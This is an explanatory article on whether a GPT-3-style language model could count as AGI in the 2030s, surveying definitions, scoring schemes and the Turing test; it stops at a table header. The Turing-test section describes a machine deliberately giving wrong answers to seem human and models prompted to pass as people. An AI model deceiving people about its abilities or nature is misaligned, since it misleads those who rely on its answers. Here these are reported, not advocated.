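# Would a GPT-3-style language model be recognised as artificial general intelligence in the 2030s?

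## What a GPT-3-style language model is and what the prediction says

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that continues a piece of text. The American company OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with broad ability at or near the human level, though definitions differ on what such a system must be able to do. After GPT-3 appeared, some people expected that a model of its kind would eventually be recognised as AGI, perhaps in the 2030s, because it imitates humans, learns, and seems to have a sense of humour. The prediction circulates in several versions. Whether it is right depends a good deal on what "a model of its kind" covers, and that depends on how such a model works.

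### Predicting the next word

A language model takes some text and gives each possible next word a probability. The chapter *Large Language Models* in Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and four candidates for the next word. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Next word | Probability | Chance of being chosen at temperature 0.8 |
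|---|---|---|
| all | 44% | 48% |
| the | 33% | 34% |
| your | 15% | 13% |
| that | 8% | 6% |

A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of candidates; four keep the arithmetic short. The program now has to choose. It can take the top word, "all", add it to the text, and run the model again on "So long and thanks for all", and so on until it has an essay. Wolfram (2023), in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, points out that always taking the top word makes for flat and sometimes repetitive prose, and that an occasional lower-ranked word gives more interesting results. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how often that happens: the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.8, which Wolfram gives as the best value for essays, the favourite gains a little and the outsiders lose. Near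 zero the favourite wins every time. Wolfram is frank that no theory stands behind the 0.8; people tried it and it worked. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which can be a whole word or a part of one.)

The model has to estimate the probabilities, because most long sequences of words have never occurred and so cannot be counted. Wolfram calculates that the roughly 40,000 common words in English can form 1.6 billion pairs and some 60 trillion triples, while the web contains perhaps a few hundred billion words. The model makes its estimates with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights.

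Training sets those numbers. The network receives a stretch of real text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Its penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "all", the penalty is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.2 bits; if it was "that", the penalty is 3.6 bits. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens. The network learns grammar and facts because they help it predict the next token, not because anyone programs them in.

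### GPT-3 and its limits

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 175 billion parameters and trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from a smaller collection of web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) highlighted the increase because GPT-3 could do tasks from few or no examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not.

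GPT-3's design was close to GPT-2's, but people used it differently. Until then, getting good performance on a language task usually meant fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead wrote the task out in the prompt. To have GPT-3 correct grammar, they gave it a faulty sentence labelled "Poor English input", a corrected version labelled "Good English output", and then a new faulty sentence. The model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and it is a large part of why people spoke of GPT-3 as a system that learns.

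GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, and kept nothing from one session to the next. It could not process images or take actions. Brown and colleagues judged that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits". They noted that the training penalty treats every token as equally important, that a useful assistant might be better thought of as acting towards goals, and that text alone leaves out much about the physical world. They named three promising remedies: learning from people what to aim for, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and adding other kinds of data such as images.

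### What later systems added, and two readings of "GPT-3-style"

Developers went on to do all three. In tuning on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. This turned a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The model writes out many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that reach the right answer. Developers also convert images and sound into numerical units that the network can process alongside text.

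Tools and memory were also added, and these can sit outside the network. When the model writes a request for a web search or a calculation, ordinary software carries it out and puts the result into the prompt. Memory software usually saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones. People call this surrounding software the harness, and it is now standard. The university course notes *Introduction to Large Language Models* describe language models as generally part of a framework that also searches the web, runs specialised computations and calls other programs.

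Some of the improvement came without any of this. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook with later additions, describes chain-of-thought prompting, a 2022 technique in which the examples in the prompt include intermediate reasoning steps. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer gave large models decent accuracy even without examples.

In the strict sense, "GPT-3-style" can mean a network that, like GPT-3, is trained only to predict text and used through written prompts, even if the network is far larger and the prompts far more sophisticated. The term can also be used loosely for any system with such a network at its core, whatever further training and software its developers have added.

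The choice between the strict and loose readings can decide by itself whether the prediction comes true. The leading assistants of 2026 all fail the strict reading. If one of their successors is recognised as AGI in 2033, the prediction will be right on the loose reading and wrong on the strict one, and a strict reader could add that Brown and colleagues had expected pure text prediction to fall short. One speaker in a World Science Festival discussion went further and argued that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from the harness, which the speaker classed as symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and program logic. That seems too strong, because feedback tuning and reinforcement learning change the network itself, and the harness would have little to work with without it. But the objection does show a weakness in the loose reading. Stretched far enough, it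 covers any system that contains a language model, and a prediction that broad runs little risk of being wrong.

A sensible middle course is to require that text prediction still supply most of what the system knows and can do. Nobody has a good way to measure that share, so the two readings need to be kept separate. The loose reading is more natural for a forecast about the 2030s, since few people in 2020 would have expected the recipe to stay the same for a decade or more.

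### Where the term AGI comes from

The prediction's other term, "artificial general intelligence", is fairly recent. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005. Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

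The obvious alternative to "artificial general intelligence" was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked "strong AI" because it implies that every existing system is "weak", and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He was not very happy with "artificial general intelligence" either, because no real system is completely general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means outside abstract mathematics. People raised both of these complaints again when they had to say what GPT-3 was.

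### The reactions of 2020 and 2021

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, made an early and unusually detailed case that GPT-3 pointed towards AGI. The hypothesis is that intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at very large scale, so more computing power and data will produce more intelligence without any new theory of the mind. Gwern uses the same penalty as above, now measured in bits per character, to argue that practice at guessing text should lead to intelligence.

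A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character. Knowing how common each letter and the space are reduces that to about 5, and knowing which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2, the sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences at a time. By Gwern's figures, people need about 0.7. The remaining gap between the model and people consists of rare, hard cases, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, whether a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead, and what each of a dozen schemers at a dinner party believes about the others. A model that closed this gap would have to get such things right, and Gwern asks how anyone could then deny that it understands.

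Gwern was wary of this argument because it was so clever, remarking that it "feels too much like a magic trick". It shows what a near-perfect predictor would have to be able to do, but not that training will ever produce one. That might take more text than exists or an absurdly large network. For Gwern the evidence came from GPT-3 itself, whose penalty had kept falling along the same curve as that of smaller models, with no sign of levelling off. But a smooth curve for the penalty is not a forecast of abilities. Gwern calculated that the penalty would still not reach the human level with another hundred to a thousand times the computing power, and admitted to not knowing what new abilities the drop would bring.

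Gwern was not defending the strict reading either. He answered the question of whether GPT was part of AGI with "Not the whole picture, but a big part." The essay then imagines a much larger model, trained on video and images as well as text, as the core of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks. According to an editor's note of October 2025, this is roughly what happened.

Discussion on internet forums ran along similar lines. One argument was that GPT-3 is not AGI, any more than a champion chess program is, because it has no memory of past exchanges and pursues no goals, but that language differs from chess in describing the whole world. A model of language therefore contains a rough model of the world, and someone might build an early AGI by putting that to use inside a larger system. Another view was that GPT-3 was AGI already. On this account "general" means only that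 a system is not confined to a narrow domain; GPT-3 passed on that count and was nowhere near human level. People who held these two views could agree on nearly everything GPT-3 could and could not do. They differed over whether the word AGI includes a standard of competence. (The claim that language models already deserve the name found better-known defenders in 2023.)

The philosophers in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of nine short responses by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, were more cautious. Annette Zimmermann's introduction reports that some in the technology world saw GPT-3 as a step towards AGI, while others, including OpenAI's chief executive, thought such claims vastly overstated. David Chalmers came closest to the prediction. He saw "hints of general intelligence" in GPT-3's range and was fascinated by the possibility of a mindless path to AGI, in which training only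 analyses the statistics of language, but doing that really well requires some general abilities. He expected language models to have limits in principle, perhaps in perception and action, and thought that coupling them to other mechanisms might overcome these limits. He thought human-level AGI was "probably decades away".

Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-3 was far from human level on most tasks and had no stable identity. It would praise science if the prompt said it was Sarah, who likes science, and criticise science if the prompt said it was Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. Carlos Montemayor raised the more basic doubt that GPT-3 was still far from the kind of attention that genuine communication requires. He argued that human language rests on shared attention to an environment and on needs that speakers care about satisfying. If he is right, a better score at prediction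 is progress on something other than communication, and Gwern's bits measure the wrong quantity. This disagreement is about what a model can learn from text, and agreeing on definitions would not resolve it.

### Four claims in one

The prediction packs together four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

- The kind of model: the system that becomes AGI will be a GPT-3-style language model, on the strict or the loose reading.
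- The markers: it will imitate humans, learn, and show humour, and these traits are good signs of general intelligence. All three were part of GPT-3's reception. Brown and colleagues reported that people had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones, in-context learning gave it a claim to learn, and Zimmermann and colleagues counted jokes among its products. Having a trait and its being good evidence are separate matters, and the dispute is often over the evidence.
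- Recognition: some person, body or procedure whose judgement carries weight will call the system AGI. A system could have the abilities and never get the title, or get the title without the abilities.
- The date: this will happen in the 2030s. Recognition in 2028 would make the date wrong even if everything else came true.

The prediction is less likely than it sounds because all four claims have to hold. If each claim has a 70% chance, given that the ones before it are true, the full prediction has about a 24% chance.

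## What the main definitions of AGI require

Whether a language model can be recognised as AGI depends on how the term is defined, and there is no agreed definition. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that each leading AI company promotes its own, and that researchers' definitions vary even more. The definitions differ over what a system must be able to do, how well it must do it, and which humans to compare it with. A model that imitates people, learns and makes jokes could be well on the way to AGI by one definition but far from it by another.

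### Reward in every computable environment

The most mathematical definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter. The paper starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up each time two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar for each right guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. A cleverer player keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

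Formally, the agent is a function that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A language model already has this form, with the text so far as its history and the next token as its action. Its score would be:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that pay out a total reward of no more than 1.
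- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Earning half the reward in the simple environment therefore adds about 500 times as much to an agent's score as earning the full reward in the complex one. Legg and Hutter needed some kind of unequal weighting because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones because they wanted to reward agents for preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as IQ tests do. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated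 formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Nobody can calculate this score. Finding the complexity of an environment means finding the shortest program that produces it, which requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this result, known as the halting problem. Researchers have worked on computable substitutes. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes one and describes the original as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their measure with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is also impossible to check in full but is still the right definition. Practical tests can look for some of the regularities that a random sequence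 should not have.

The definition can rank some simple cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter place it below a very basic program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats the action that brought the most reward. They do not know how high a person would score, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might do comparatively well, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The scale therefore has no established human level, and it sets no score at which a system becomes AGI.

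Another problem is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language, or strictly on which theoretical computer, called the reference machine, runs the program. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But each bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 30 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a billion. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, cites a result that a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent optimal under the measure. This is a serious problem for a measure that its designers meant to be objective. It weakens the informal idea less, and most later definitions kept that idea in some form.

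### Paid work, and levels of performance

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fletcher and Khan also cite Google's definition, which is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's definition is more demanding because a system has to outperform people rather than match them. It also covers different tasks, because much paid work, such as nursing and plumbing, is partly physical.

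Neither wording specifies which humans to use for the comparison. Fletcher and Khan mention the best person at each task, a person picked at random, and an average over all of humanity. "Most" is equally vague. A system that could do the work of every lawyer and accountant, but of no cleaner or cook, would cover a larger share of wages than of jobs, so it might qualify if "most" is measured by wages but not if it is measured by jobs. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a more definite test for what he prefers to call "transformative AI". An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it based on its work without knowing that it is an AI, and transformative AI arrives when agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Mann's test therefore requires imitation. The charter has no such condition, so imitation and humour count under its definition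 only so far as somebody pays for them.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One side of the grid is generality, which is either narrow or general. The other is performance, in five steps above "no AI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the steps:

| Level | Performance required |
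|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human |

To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that standard across most tasks. The tasks are mental rather than physical and include what Morris and colleagues call metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill. Many narrow systems rank high. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) shows part of the grid, with the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly listed as Expert, and Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso. In the general column, Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023, such as ChatGPT and Google's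 Bard, at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", and left every higher level empty.

On a literal reading, then, researchers at a leading laboratory had already called language models a kind of AGI by 2023. Few people would accept "Emerging AGI" as the recognition the prediction is about, and people who use the scheme often require the next level up. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes "Competent AGI" as the standard and explains it as roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks. This is easier to meet than the original standard, because Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. The median programmer writes much better code than the median person, who doesn't program.

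Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, a principle that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also records. A system that reached the 50th percentile only by predicting text would therefore still be Competent, which leaves room for the mindless path to AGI that interested David Chalmers in 2020. But the grid has no fixed list of tasks, so placing a system on it depends partly on judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to the two-way split between narrow and general, and propose five grades of generality based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which finds that existing efforts neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare systems with people robustly enough.

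### Adaptation with limited knowledge and resources

Other researchers think that intelligence should not be defined by a list of tasks. Pei Wang, who developed a reasoning system called NARS, defines it as the capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains the last phrase. The system is finite, so it lacks the memory and time to consider everything. It is open, so it can encounter tasks and facts that its designers did not foresee. And it works in real time, so an answer can come too late to be useful. Adapting means using past experience to predict new situations and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands.

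A calculator or a search engine can outperform people without meeting any of this. GPT-3 is a harder case. Its training was a long process of adjustment to text, but after that it could adapt only within a single prompt. In-context learning gives it some claim under Wang's definition, though a thin one. A system that kept learning while in use would have a much better claim, whether or not it sounded human. (François Chollet's definition, which makes intelligence a matter of how efficiently a system acquires new skills, belongs to the same family.)

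Bennett builds on Wang. He calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and others as well. He includes the body and the hardware in the comparison, because the same program can succeed or fail depending on what runs it and who judges the result. He also takes into account how many examples and how much energy a system needs to adapt. Bennett defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" has to set priorities, plan, and carry out useful experiments. To do so, it needs autonomy, its own motives, an ability to learn cause and effect, and a sense of when to explore and when to act on what it already knows.

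Bennett's standard of an artificial scientist is demanding, especially because a single gap is enough to fail it. If a model can do a thousand things that a scientist cannot, and the scientist can do one thing that the model cannot, neither is more adaptable than the other, and the model is not yet an AGI. A system with great strengths and odd gaps, which is how most people would describe a language model, will fail this kind of test for a long time. Bennett also predicts that large models such as GPT-4 will always struggle with novelty, because there are by definition few examples of anything novel. The definition does not depend on this prediction, so someone could accept the artificial scientist as the right target and still expect a descendant of GPT-3 to reach it, particularly as Bennett expects AGI to combine several methods and already classes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a hybrid.

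### Ten areas of ability and a score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to turn a definition of AGI into a numerical score. They define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that is based on about a century of test results and underlies most modern intelligence tests. They gave each ability a weight of 10%, divided it into narrower abilities, and adapted human tests for AI systems. A score of 100% signifies AGI.

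| Area (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | half of the marks for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | half of induction, all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | all of sound, most of vision |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | everywhere |
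| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | mainly for inventing facts |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | all of visual reasoning and scanning, half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | rhythm, music and speech sounds |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | all but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. For adaptation, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and must infer it from being told "right" or "wrong". For memory storage, a user might ask how the draft novel from yesterday ended, or what was on the shopping list. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage. They could hold a long document in the prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues count that as working memory. They call the use of a very long prompt in place of lasting memory a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness, and say it will not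 work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also consider it a contortion to use search tools to make up for a model's invented facts.

This matters for the loose reading of "GPT-3-style", because a harness that saves notes can make an assistant appear to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer a memory that builds experience into the model, for instance through a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But their test questions cover only whether the system remembers the novel or the list, and a good enough system of notes might well answer them. It is not obvious how a grader should mark an assistant that passes this way.

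A model that, like GPT-3, has no vision or hearing scores nothing in those two areas, so it cannot exceed 80%. It also loses 8% from working memory (2% for sound, 4% for vision and 2% for linking different kinds of input), which lowers the maximum to 72%. If the model also stores nothing after training, it loses another 10%, and the maximum falls to 62%, about five points above GPT-5's score. To reach 62%, it would need perfect marks in everything else, including the speed tests, some of which need images, sound or a mouse. On this definition, no amount of scaling would make a GPT-3-style model in the strict sense an AGI.

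The score of 57% is old, but in August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the framework is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed data set, but two graders could reach different totals. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, so 57% is not a safe estimate for current models.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% stands for someone who has mastered every tested area, so 57% does not mean slightly more than half of an ordinary person's ability. Full marks require more than a college degree implies, since many graduates have forgotten their calculus and cannot keep a beat. The definition leaves out physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues also keep it separate from economic definitions, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.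 That argument works against defining AGI by profit, but less well against the definition in OpenAI's charter, since no narrow product outperforms people at most kinds of work.

### How much the score depends on the arithmetic

Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are only one possibility, and the choice affects the scores considerably. If the three school subjects (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) count for 20% each and the other seven areas share the remaining 40%, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 74%. If the school subjects count for only 5% each, it falls to about 48%. GPT-4 scores 41% under the first weighting and 20% under the second. GPT-5 stays well ahead of GPT-4 in every case, so the weights don't account for the progress between them, though the remaining distance to AGI does partly depend on the weights.

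Adding up the areas is more questionable than weighting them. A sum allows a strength in one area to make up for a total failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall and 0% for memory storage, which would be functionally impaired by a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

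M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten area scores, and p controls how far a strong area can compensate for a weak one. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak areas even more. For two areas with scores of 100 and 1, the three means are 50.5, 10 and about 2. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The current version of the paper gives GPT-5 a total of 57%, not the 58% he uses.

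The principle is reasonable, but the 24% figure is less trustworthy. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero and leaves the harmonic mean undefined. Fourati therefore replaces zero with a floor of one-millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of one-thousandth would give 31%, and one-billionth would give 8%. No fact about GPT-5 makes one floor more correct than another. Fourati also considers a future model that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise no better. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. His measure therefore depends largely on the memory storage score, which may be the right thing to look at but is already visible in GPT-5's profile.

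Fourati also cites as support GPT-5's score of between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, which is nearer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things on different scales and could be close by chance.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) explain in *On the Measure of a Model* that any average has a further weakness, because two systems can have the same mean score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose plotting success against difficulty and looking at the shape of the curve. A general system, in their sense, succeeds on the easier tasks, and its success rate then falls cleanly as the tasks get harder. They would also drop the word "intelligence" from evaluation, because one can measure how broadly and reliably a model performs without assuming that a single inner trait is responsible.

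### Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a common factor, g for "general intelligence", accounts for the pattern. In human data, a single factor typically explains 40–60% of the differences in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a common factor in language models' scores on AI benchmarks.

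He collected scores for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of late 2025, on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis used five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Only 19 models had results on all five. He then found the weighted sum of the five scores that best captures the differences between models. It captured 90% of them, far more than g does in people.

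Much of that has an ordinary explanation. Benchmark scores rise together partly because newer models are better at everything, just as shoe size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's linear rise over time and repeated the calculation, the share fell to 77%, which is still high. But the models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks, so a common factor in the scores doesn't necessarily reflect a common ability.

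Krakauer also found that the share of the differences between models explained by one factor had declined. It was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. On a set of four benchmarks, it was only 64% for the newest group. He interprets this as a sign that developers at first all relied on larger networks and more data, then began to specialise in reasoning, code or tool use.

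Krakauer warns that the small samples make rigorous conclusions provisional, and that the newest group, with four models and four benchmarks, is too small to test. He is more confident that the fall from 92% to 77% shows real divergence between designs, but two groups of seven models seem weak evidence for that. Higher scores could also explain the fall. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups, and when models score near the top of a benchmark, their scores differ less and correlations tend to weaken. Krakauer notes that this makes a benchmark useless for such analysis, but he does not rule it out as a reason for the fall.

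Even a very strong general factor would not mean that any model is an AGI. The factor describes how models differ from one another, so a group of weak models could show it as clearly as a group of strong ones. The five benchmarks also leave out long-term memory, sight and hearing, the areas where GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost most of their marks in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) interpreted a similar pattern differently. As Krakauer reports, they analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor explained about 66% of the differences. They preferred to call this factor "artificial general achievement". The models' results fitted what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and skill already acquired. They gave little evidence of fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about something new. On this view, a model's high benchmark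 scores do not show how well it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

This is probably the better interpretation of the models they studied, since benchmarks of knowledge and schoolwork cannot distinguish the two abilities. It may not hold for later models. On what Hendrycks and colleagues call on-the-spot reasoning, which is close to fluid intelligence, GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 and GPT-5 scored 7.

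### The definitions against the three markers

Suppose a model could converse like a person, pick up new tasks from examples in the prompt, and make jokes that people find funny, but could do little else. Learning is the only one of these three markers that any of the six definitions clearly requires, and the kind required is often one that GPT-3 lacked. The closest thing to a test of human-like conversation is in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, where up to 3% of the score depends on a voice that sounds natural and keeps up a conversation. None of the definitions lists humour, but it could count indirectly, because good jokes draw on cultural knowledge and a grasp of what other people believe, both of which Hendrycks and colleagues test.

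| Definition | Imitation required? | Learning required? | Humour required? | What else it requires | Would the three markers be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No | In effect, because an agent must discover what earns reward | No | Reward across all computable environments | No yes-or-no answer; the model gets a score that nobody can compute |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Not by name, though much paid work depends on it | No | Autonomy, and better results than humans at most economically valuable work | No |
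| Morris and colleagues | No | Yes, among the metacognitive tasks | No | Performance at a stated level across most mental tasks | At most as "Emerging AGI" |
| Wang | No | Yes, as continuing adaptation | No | Limited resources, openness to new tasks, work in real time | Doubtful; learning within a prompt is a weak form of adaptation |
| Bennett | No | Yes, including cause and effect | No | Planning, experiments, autonomy, and adaptation as general as a human scientist's | No |
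| Hendrycks and colleagues | Only for a natural voice, up to 3% | Yes, including 10% for lasting memory | No | Full marks in ten areas, including vision, hearing and speed | No |

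## Imitating humans and the Turing test

The main definitions of AGI give little weight to imitating humans, but the oldest and best-known test of machine intelligence, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, depends on it. Language models have now passed a standard version of the test, which has added to old doubts about what it measures.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with the other two, who are known only as X and Y. At the end, the interrogator must say which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, so if asked about his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because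 the man can type the same thing. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. The typed messages exclude looks, voice and physical skill but allow almost any subject, and his sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. Turing accepted that the game puts machines at a disadvantage. Slow arithmetic would immediately give away a person pretending to be a computer, and a machine might likewise lose because it thinks differently from humans. He thought this would not matter if a machine won anyway, so a pass would count as evidence of thinking even though a failure would show very little.

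A machine might also have to hide some of its abilities. Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In his paper, the answer to a sum comes after a pause of 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. So the game rewarded resemblance to people as well as intelligence from the beginning.

Turing's standard was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when a machine played the game as when a man and a woman played it. He separately predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures belong to a forecast separate from the standard, and Turing's text confirms this. People often treat them as the pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of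 a competition at the University of Reading relied on them to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Machines have since done better in five-minute chats than he predicted, but people still dispute whether they think.

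### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known modern version of the Turing test at the University of California San Diego. They released their first results in 2025 and later added a longer test. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The median round contained eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

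Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they supplied recent news and other facts that the human players would know. In the persona prompt, they also asked it to play an introverted young person who follows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they tested GPT-4o with the basic prompt and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and fits them into ready-made replies. They included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

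The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine over the real person. Pure guessing would give 50%.

| System and prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
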